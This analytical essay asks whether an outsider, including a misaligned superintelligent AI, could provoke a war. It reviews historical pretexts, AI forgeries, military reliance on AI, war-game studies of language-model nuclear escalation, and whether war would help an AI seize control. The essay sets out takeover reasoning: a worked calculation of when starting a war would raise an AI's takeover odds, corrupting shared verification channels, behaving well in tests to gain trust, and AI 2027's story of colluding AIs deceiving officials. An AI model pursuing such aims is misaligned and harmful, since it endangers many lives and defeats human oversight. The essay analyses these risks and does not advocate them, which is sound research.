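Writers disagree about whether anyone chose this war. A 2013 essay from E-International Relations suggests it may have been inadvertent, growing out of moves meant to apply pressure. The historian Hal Brands responds to this common view by arguing that Egyptian leaders were aware of the danger when they mobilized and imposed the blockade. Both may be right, since Nasser could have accepted a serious risk of war while hoping to win without one.

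The Soviet Union probably did not want a full war. Historians still argue about its motives, but it may have hoped that an Egyptian show of force would protect its ally Syria, and some Soviet officials may have believed the report. Even if this is the best example of an outsider starting a war, the Soviet Union lost control of what it started. By late May it was urging Egypt not to fire first, and Israel then defeated the armies Moscow had equipped.

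### The planted story about Qatar

Shortly after midnight on May 24, 2017, hackers published a false story on the website of Qatar's state news agency. It quoted the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, praising Iran and the Palestinian group Hamas. Qatar quickly announced that hackers were responsible and that the emir had not made the remarks. Broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting them as real. On June 5 those two countries, along with Bahrain and Egypt, cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their borders, ports and airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

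As in 1967, the lie mattered even though its target denied it almost at once, because the accusing governments did not want to be corrected. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for most of 2014 over its support for Islamist movements and its broadcaster Al Jazeera. Most of the 13 demands they issued in June 2017, including the closure of Al Jazeera, repeated old complaints. The planted story gave them an occasion to act, but it is hard to believe that it changed their opinion of Qatar.

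It isn't clear that an outsider planted it. In July 2017 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, one party to the dispute created its own excuse.

The dispute also stopped short of war, despite great hostility and a very large difference in military strength. Qatar hosted a major American air base, Turkey sent troops to support it, and Kuwait mediated. That September the emir of Kuwait said military action had been averted. Qatar was rich enough to bring in food by other routes, so the blockade never forced it to choose between surrendering and fighting. An outsider who wanted a war would have had to overcome the efforts of several governments to prevent one.

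### Staged pretexts at Mukden and Gleiwitz

Two of the most famous faked provocations came from people who had already decided to fight.

On the night of September 18, 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near the Chinese city of Mukden. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese troops and attacked their barracks. Within months the Japanese army had occupied all of Manchuria.

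The government in Tokyo had not authorized the attack. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, mention it as a rare modern exception to the rule that governments, not rogue officers, start wars. In a sense the plotters were a third party who dragged two governments into a conflict. But they could do this because they commanded Japanese troops and could follow their lie with an invasion before Tokyo reacted. An outsider with only the explosives could have damaged a railway, and the two governments would still have had to decide how to respond.

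On August 31, 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of a man they had murdered, to serve as evidence of a Polish attack. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler had told his generals on August 22 that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war and that it didn't matter whether it was plausible. He had originally ordered the invasion for August 26, five days before the incident.

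The trick persuaded few people abroad, and Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after the invasion. The failure to persuade hardly mattered to Hitler, who needed nobody's agreement to invade. A real outsider has a much harder task, because its forgery must change a government's decision. Successful pretexts of this kind therefore make starting a war with a forgery look easier than it is.

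### Do wars start by accident?

People who think an outsider could easily set off a war often picture international politics as a powder keg that any spark can ignite. The usual example is the First World War. On June 28, 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Serbian officers had helped arm Princip's group. Less than six weeks after the shooting, most of the great powers of Europe were at war.

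Many historians now reject the powder-keg account. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, writes that modern research suggests the First World War began from deliberate choices, and asks whether any war has started by accident. According to an article in Time, the German chancellor and military "seized this opportunity to provoke a Continental war". The historian Michael Howard thinks leaders would have handled the crisis very differently if people had not generally considered war an acceptable way to settle disputes. Serious crises in the Balkans in 1908–09 and 1912–13 had not led to a general European war.

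The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *History Teaches*, goes further and doubts that "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" was ever a major problem in international politics. A false warning of attack would exploit this fear. Trachtenberg says the main historical support for its importance is a reading of the 1914 crisis that the evidence contradicts. Fearon likewise finds that worries about striking first appeared only late in that crisis and competed with concern about the political damage of looking like the aggressor. France kept its troops ten kilometers back from the border to avoid an incident.

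Wars that begin this way are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars, in which a state attacks because it believes the other side is about to. He found only three among all the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 war. If Trachtenberg's account is right, the First World War doesn't belong on the list. The 1967 war would remain, and it also followed the best-known false warning.

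Preventive wars, which aim to stop a rival from growing stronger over the longer term, seem to be more common. Trachtenberg writes in *My Story* (2021) that he doubted such shifts in power mattered much until he tested the idea by studying the years from 1945 to 1952. According to a discussion on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, his work on 1914 found similar preventive thinking in Germany, Russia and France. An outsider would therefore probably do better to feed a long-term fear than to fake an imminent attack, but this would take years, and the fear usually needs some basis in fact.

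Many violent incidents between hostile states have also ended without a war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States chose not to retaliate. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, uses this case to argue that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that rivals often find ways to back down. Pottinger and Turpin add two incidents between the United States and China. An American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both, but neither created a serious possibility of war.

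These real incidents were at least as provocative as most things an outsider could fake. Pottinger and Turpin conclude that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. They rely on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth through the twentieth centuries and found it hard to find an accidental one. Blainey considered optimism about winning far more dangerous than anger. In 1914 some German officers expected to defeat France within four to six weeks, while most British ministers expected Germany to lose within months. On this view, an outsider who lied to a government would be most dangerous if it told the government that it would win quickly.

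Pottinger and Turpin are arguing for stronger deterrence of China over Taiwan, and they overstate the claim that wars don't start by accident. Almost no war is accidental if that means nobody decided to fight. But an outsider only needs a leader to choose war deliberately because of a false belief, which is compatible with the evidence that leaders choose their wars. The historical work does undermine the idea that one shocking incident is enough to start a war.

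The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* defends a more moderate version of the old view. A third party's provocation can grow into war if other conditions speed up the escalation, such as uncertainty about what is happening or weapons that could disable an enemy's command systems. This seems right, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war is a fair example. But those conditions would usually have to exist before the third party acted.

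### How much depends on existing hostility

In Fearon's model, countries weigh the costs of war against what they could gain, which explains why it would be so hard to start a war between countries with no serious quarrel. If two neighbors want little from each other, even a small war costs more than the prize is worth. Once their combined costs exceed the value of the prize, there is always a settlement both sides would prefer to war. No lie about who would win can change that, because the two sides' estimates of the probability that one of them wins can't differ by more than 1. So an outsider would first have to give the countries something to fight over.

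A superintelligent AI might try to create a quarrel over many years, for example by supporting a separatist movement. States have often done this to their rivals. But the people it supports have their own aims, and both governments would have many chances to notice and compare information. For example, if American officials received a forged message about a planned Canadian invasion, they would probably phone the Canadian government.

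High hostility between the two parties makes the outsider's work easier in almost every way. The gains from war seem large compared with the losses, each side expects the other to lie, and troops may already be near the border. A false report could then turn a crisis that would have ended peacefully into a war, or start a war years earlier than it would otherwise have come. It is usually impossible to tell afterwards which happened, or whether the report made any difference. Egypt and Israel, for example, might have fought in 1967 or soon after even without the Soviet message.

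Even then, an outsider could not count on success. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that explaining why a particular crisis became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If uncertainty is what prevents a settlement, the facts that would let an observer predict the war would also let the two governments avoid it. Fearon's conditions only make war possible. An outsider who knew both sides' secrets could predict more than either government, but would still have to guess how a few frightened people would react.

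Suppose, for illustration, that a well-made lie raises the chance of war in a tense crisis from 10% to 20%. There would still be no war four times out of five, and each failure might lead the two sides to compare what they had been told. This would be a poor plan for an outsider that needed one particular war by a certain date, but an outsider that would benefit from a war between almost any two major powers could wait for a bad crisis and try then.

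## What could AI add to the risk of a provoked war?

To start a war deliberately, an outsider has to deceive people who can order an attack. AI could help from outside a government by forging evidence and stirring up public anger. It could also help from inside, because governments now use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and draft options for leaders. Unlike forgery, working from inside requires a position of trust, which armed forces are already giving AI systems for their own reasons.

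### Forgeries in recent wars

On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and the government had warned two weeks earlier that one might appear. Zelensky quickly posted a real video rejecting it, and there is no sign that any Ukrainian unit surrendered because of it.

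Later fakes reached many more people. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video showed a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. During the war between Israel and Iran the next month, the BBC's fact-checkers found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views in total. But the air forces involved could learn what had happened from radar and their own pilots' reports, so they had little reason to rely on a video.

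Some of the best-documented forgeries of 2026 come from the war in Ukraine. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes Russian sources using AI-generated videos to claim territory that Russia has not seized. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a November clip, which ISW considers AI-doctored, of a supposed Russian artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka. Other fakes have the same purpose as the Zelensky video. The website gen-ai.news (2026), in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, cites research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on fake videos of two lawmakers that drew about 130,000 views in two weeks.

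None of these forgeries is known to have changed a state's decision. But they are a poor test of whether a fake could start a war, because people made them during conflicts already under way, mostly to affect morale. Someone trying to provoke a war might send a forgery privately to one government during a crisis, and the public might never hear about it.

Forgeries can also make true evidence less convincing. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side in a war cast doubt on documented events. They begin with the American strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Such doubt could make a provocation harder to undo, since a falsely accused government needs to prove its innocence. Its photographs of an empty border will do less to calm its rival if they might be fake. An in-person inspection,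 like the one Egypt's chief of staff made in Syria in 1967, is much harder to forge.

### Forgeries that arrive through trusted channels

A forgery is more likely to succeed if it comes from someone whose job is to report to the people in charge. In December 2026 the Russian military reportedly dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances that never happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), which cites ISW. If this is true, an officer apparently used AI to forge videos that got into his own army's reporting, and his superiors eventually found out.

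Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations, has similar worries. He thinks AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). According to a Ukrainian summary (InternetUA, 2026, *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*), AI hoaxes had reached Bradley's own staff, and he sees a major challenge in protecting intelligence databases from hostile AI agents that could quietly alter them. An altered database could be far more dangerous than a popular fake video, because analysts would use the database to check the video.

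### How much armed forces rely on AI

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel has also used AI to recommend targets in Gaza, and that Ukraine uses it to combine battlefield data and make recommendations.

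These systems mostly help armed forces fight wars that leaders have already chosen. No public evidence shows that an AI advised the American or Israeli government to attack Iran. But fast targeting could indirectly affect a decision to go to war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

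An AI adviser could encourage this kind of overconfidence without forging anything. It could report accurately how many targets it can find in a day and say nothing about whether hitting them would win the war.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Even a president who alone can order a launch depends on other people and machines to know whether an attack is under way.

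### Do officers follow a machine's advice?

An AI adviser can mislead officers only if they listen to it. Researchers call relying too heavily on a machine "automation bias" and rejecting its good advice "algorithm aversion".

Kahn and colleagues tested both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets to 702 young people with some university education who had taken the same test in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

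In the easier rounds, people had enough information to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the young civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

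Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer, apparently including people who had been right from the start.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying on test results is sensible, but it would help an AI that behaved well in tests in order to gain influence later. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore check an AI least after it has given good advice for years.

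Experience with AI seems to help, but not steadily. In the survey of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people with the least experience were slightly averse to algorithms. People who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those with the most experience.

Neither study involved generals or ministers, and identifying an aircraft is very different from deciding on war. A leader usually has more time than the cadets did and several advisers to consult, but may also know less about AI. Teaching officers simply to distrust machines would not be safe either. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

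### Language models in war games

Cadets in these experiments got simple advice about a picture. A language model can also recommend what a country should do in a crisis, and researchers have used war games to test which actions models select.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight countries and could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three situations.

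All five models escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to build up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions when the game began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that safety training matters a lot.

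Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, a model led each of two nuclear superpowers. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

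| Model | Nuclear threats or displays, or worse | Tactical nuclear use, or worse | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike, or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself, so the 7% for Gemini is a single case. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive actions.

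GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use far more often when games had a deadline, in all of its appearances compared with 17% in open-ended games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Researchers have since studied related questions without repeating Payne's games. The closest study is a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 scenarios with various countries in the leading role, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

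Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from how the two studies count nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counted if a model used nuclear weapons even once. A model with an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), which is still far below the 64 to 86% in the table. The rest of the difference may come from the game itself, in which rivals kept escalating and some scenarios ended in defeat at a fixed deadline.

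A third test made nuclear use look even more attractive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the situation and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of English runs when its side was already winning, but never in Japanese.

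All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers in one, reached at least the tactical level in 64% of its appearances in another, and almost always launched in the third. These rates depend so much on the test that none of them is a reliable estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Asking the same question again can also change the advice. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something less drastic in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again.

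### Escalating in a game and inciting a war

In these games, a model tries to win for the country it leads or advises. An AI that wanted to incite a war would be trying to get two countries to fight each other for its own benefit, and it would have to mislead real people who could talk to each other and ask other advisers. None of the games tests this. A model's aggression in a game also doesn't show that it has a hidden aim, and a model that has one could recommend restraint in every test.

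The games do show that models will deceive an opponent when it helps them win. In Payne's study, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which made it look reliable. Once the stakes rose, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its actions. However, the rules invited deception by letting players announce one action and take another, and the opponent was another model.

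An aggressive AI adviser could also make war more likely by accident. If it often suggested nuclear threats when leaders asked for options in a crisis, they might make more of these threats. This would be a serious danger even if no AI ever sought power, but it is different from a takeover because nobody would have planned the war.

### Johnson's case for catalytic nuclear war

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021), James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, argues that AI makes it easier for a third party to set off a nuclear war between two other countries. He acknowledges that many considered such a provocation unworkable during the Cold War, but he thinks a third party may no longer need its own bomb, because it could manipulate the information on which nuclear powers base their decisions.

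His summary for the Modern War Institute, *artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, explains why. Modern command systems collect more data than people can check, so leaders under pressure rely more on quick judgments and machines. Some of these systems serve both nuclear and ordinary forces, so it is harder to tell what an intruder is after. AI also makes convincing fakes easier to produce. A third party could deceive both countries at once, so that each blames the other, and leaders in a crisis already tend to expect the worst.

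Johnson's main example did not involve AI. In 2016 a website published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defense ministry then said the report was false.

The case shows that a senior minister may react to a crude fake before checking it. But a denial settled the matter, even though the two countries had no diplomatic relations. A tweet also takes almost no effort, whereas an attack would have needed the agreement of many people, some of whom would presumably have asked for better evidence than a website.

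The usual reply to Johnson is that governments check alarming evidence through several channels. In November 1979, a training exercise was mistakenly loaded into an American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and did not retaliate. Johnson acknowledges that software might expose a forgery in time, or that the accused country might reassure its rival through private contacts.

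This reply depends on the channels being independent. Suppose a government has three channels for checking a report, and each has an 80% chance of exposing a forgery. If they fail independently, a forgery gets past all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if all three rely on the same AI system to judge whether evidence is real, one mistake could make them all fail together, and the figure could be as high as 20%. An AI that wanted a war could do much more damage by becoming part of these checks than by making better fakes.

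Checking also takes time. The United States and Russia can wait because of their missile submarines. India and Pakistan have much less time because they are neighbors, and Johnson considers countries with weaker command systems more vulnerable. His argument seems strongest for a crisis between India and Pakistan, and weaker for the superpower war that Cold War strategists feared.

Johnson relies mostly on invented scenarios, so it is hard to say how much AI has raised the risk. India and Pakistan fought in 2025 amid many false reports, and neither used nuclear weapons. This is only slightly reassuring, because even if AI had raised the chance of nuclear war in such a crisis from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the crisis would most likely still have ended without one.

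### One model advising both sides

To make two rival governments overconfident, an outsider would have to tell each a different story that fit secret information. An AI that advised both would already have that information. It could give each government an inflated estimate of its own chances in a war, and it might know how much each was willing to concede.

An honest AI in the same position could help keep the peace. It could give both governments the same estimate of who would win a war, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a deal. But it could also make the same mistake on both sides. For instance, if it treated ordinary troop movements as preparations for an attack, each government would become more afraid of the other.

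There is little evidence about how copies of a model behave as rivals. In Payne's study, each model played one game against itself. The Claude copies reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. The Gemini copies reached it on turn 1. The GPT-5.2 copies reached it on turn 6 but kept playing until turn 40. One game per model is weak evidence, but the results suggest that copies won't automatically cooperate when they have opposing goals.

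Copies may also give rivals different advice without any hidden aim. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. The gap may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' policies.

The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's AI systems with their war plans. Smaller rivals might buy AI systems from the same company, or separately adopt the same freely available model. Even then, to start a war deliberately, the copies in both capitals would have to share a hidden aim and pursue it despite opposing instructions.

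## Would a war help an AI take control?

In the Cold War version of a catalytic war, the third country starts the fighting and watches from a distance. An AI could rarely keep its distance, because the computers it runs on would probably be in one or both of the countries at war. So even an AI able to start a war might have good reasons not to.

### What an AI could gain

A war would probably help an AI most by giving it more authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect armed forces to cede control to AI without a coup. A force without AI would lose to a force that had it, so no government could safely remove it, and each further transfer of control would look sensible. War would presumably speed this up, because commanders would have less time to think about each transfer and people might die within days if they refused one.

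Fear of defeat can also make leaders accept larger risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb, which some of its designers feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. But he set that limit during a world war, so war doesn't always make people reckless.

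A war could also give an AI more machines. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast of a race between the United States and China, compares its AI-run factories to the war economies of the 1940s, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the story, both governments set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. This would be valuable to an AI that depends on human helpers, because the robots could replace them. However, the United States converted its factories so successfully in the 1940s partly because enemy bombers couldn't reach them.

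War would also make it harder for governments to cooperate on AI safety. Two countries at war would be very unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centers, or to share evidence that a model had deceived its developers. But rivalry can prevent cooperation even without a war. In *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American company's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

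Leaders busy with a war would have less time to worry about their AI systems, but their security services would be more alert than in peacetime. *AI 2027* suggests that this might not hurt the AI much. In the story, fear of Chinese spies leads to wiretaps and security clearances at the American company, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, in case they become whistleblowers. It also puts its AI in charge of cybersecurity, because nothing else is as good at keeping the Chinese out. The measures catch a human spy but leave the company more dependent on a system that is working against it.

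The last supposed gain, weaker opponents, is less convincing than it sounds. Pistono and Yampolskiy had it in mind when they imagined humanity destroying or weakening itself. Countries at war become stronger at first, because they call up soldiers and build weapons. Countries that stay out lose little. An AI gains from the damage only if the war reduces people's ability to resist it more than it reduces the AI's own ability to act.

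### Why its hardware would be a target

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why states would attack AI hardware even if they had no other quarrel. If a country close to building a superintelligence loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Each country can expect the others to reason like this, so none can safely rush to get ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

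Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation. A state would start with spying. It could then secretly sabotage a training run, for example by making chips fail more often, and later launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centers and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are "likely unnecessary" because sabotage is relatively easy. They also think nobody could stop such strikes, since no existing defense protects an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

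The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that quiet sabotage will be enough. Officials in *AI 2027* expect that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably require physical strikes, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan. If a superhuman AI defends its own computers, hacking them may become so hard that missiles are the only option left, and its defenses could therefore make a bombing more likely.

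States have already begun to attack data centers for more ordinary reasons. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. Cloud companies separate these zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running, but an enemy with several drones can hit more than one zone.

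Then in October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, calls such attacks a new front in war. Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers because banks, companies and government offices need them, and neither country appears to have been trying to stop a dangerous AI. An AI running in the same buildings would still have suffered the same damage.

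An AI would also lose what it needs to recover from a war. Chip plants are few and hard to replace. In *AI 2027*, one Taiwanese company makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan for that reason. Data centers also need electricity from grids that people run and repair. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans* (TAI stands for transformative AI) concludes that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably doom itself, since people make the replacement parts. A war that killed far fewer people could still cut off the supply of a part that only one factory makes.

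### A simple test

Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of taking control without a war. A war would give it more authority and factories, raising its chance to 0.5 if its hardware survived. The hardware has a 0.5 chance of surviving the war, and the AI cannot take control without it. Starting a war would therefore give the AI a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of taking control, which is lower than its chance without one.

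These numbers are invented. With the other numbers unchanged, war helps the AI only if the hardware is more than 60% likely to survive (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each matters.

| Assumption changed | Chance of success with war | Chance without war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| The hardware has a 0.8 chance of surviving | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
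| War raises the chance to 0.7 if the hardware survives | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.3 |
| The AI keeps a 0.2 chance after losing its main hardware | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 | 0.3 |
| The AI has only a 0.1 chance in peacetime | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The second and third rows are hard to achieve together. A war that frightens leaders into handing over their armies is likely to threaten their data centers too. A small, distant war might leave the hardware 95% likely to survive but raise the AI's chance only from 0.3 to 0.33. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 0.31, barely above the original 0.3. The best war for an AI would be like the Second World War for the United States, which was frightening enough to transform the economy but too far away to destroy the factories.

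The fourth row depends on backups. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage drives, so a copy could easily survive in a country at peace or in a supporter's basement. But somebody would have to run that copy, and running many copies takes thousands of advanced chips, which would be scarcer after a war. Loyal human supporters would improve an AI's chances of surviving and being run again.

The last row seems the most worrying. An AI whose developers suspect it or are about to replace it has much less to lose than one that people trust more every month, whose chance of success may rise from 0.3 to 0.5 if it waits. The AI that finally takes over in *AI 2027* waits unusually long before betraying anyone because it cares so much about succeeding reliably. If real systems reasoned like this, the ones most tempted to start a war would mostly be in a weak position, with the least access to generals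 and presidents.

The deterrence argument implies that rivals may sabotage a leading AI project in peacetime too, which complicates the test. That risk should be factored into the 0.3. The more likely sabotage is, the less an AI loses by risking a war.

### How published scenarios use war

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI race continues but the United States and China never fight. By December 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 advises most senior American officials. It could probably escalate a chaotic situation into a crisis and use that as a pretext for a coup. But people might still manage to switch it off, so it prefers ordinary lobbying.

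Agent-5 uses the fear of war instead. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying drones and missiles and to prepare for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist them, and the generals agree to take humans out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same case about the Americans. Both countries then build the weapons, so each warning helps make the other true.

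In 2029 the two sides agree to stop and to replace their AIs with a single successor that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The deal is a sham. The American and Chinese AIs have different aims but do not want to fight each other, so they design the successor to serve both their aims. In 2030, when robots can already do people's work, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

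The story illustrates what its writers find plausible and isn't evidence that events would go this way. It shows in detail how an AI could get most of the benefits of a war without one. But this outcome depends on a great deal of luck, because two heavily armed countries must get through a frantic arms race without a single fatal misjudgment, and two hostile AIs must reach a secret bargain that no human detects. The writers say in their general conclusions that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, so they don't regard peace as assured.

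RAND's 2025 study of human extinction, led by Michael Vermeer, considers actual nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's three routes from AI to nuclear use. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. Deception is the closest of the three to inciting a war. RAND divides it into "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, and "hard" disinformation, such as false technical signals.

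RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction by any of these routes. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and rebuild.

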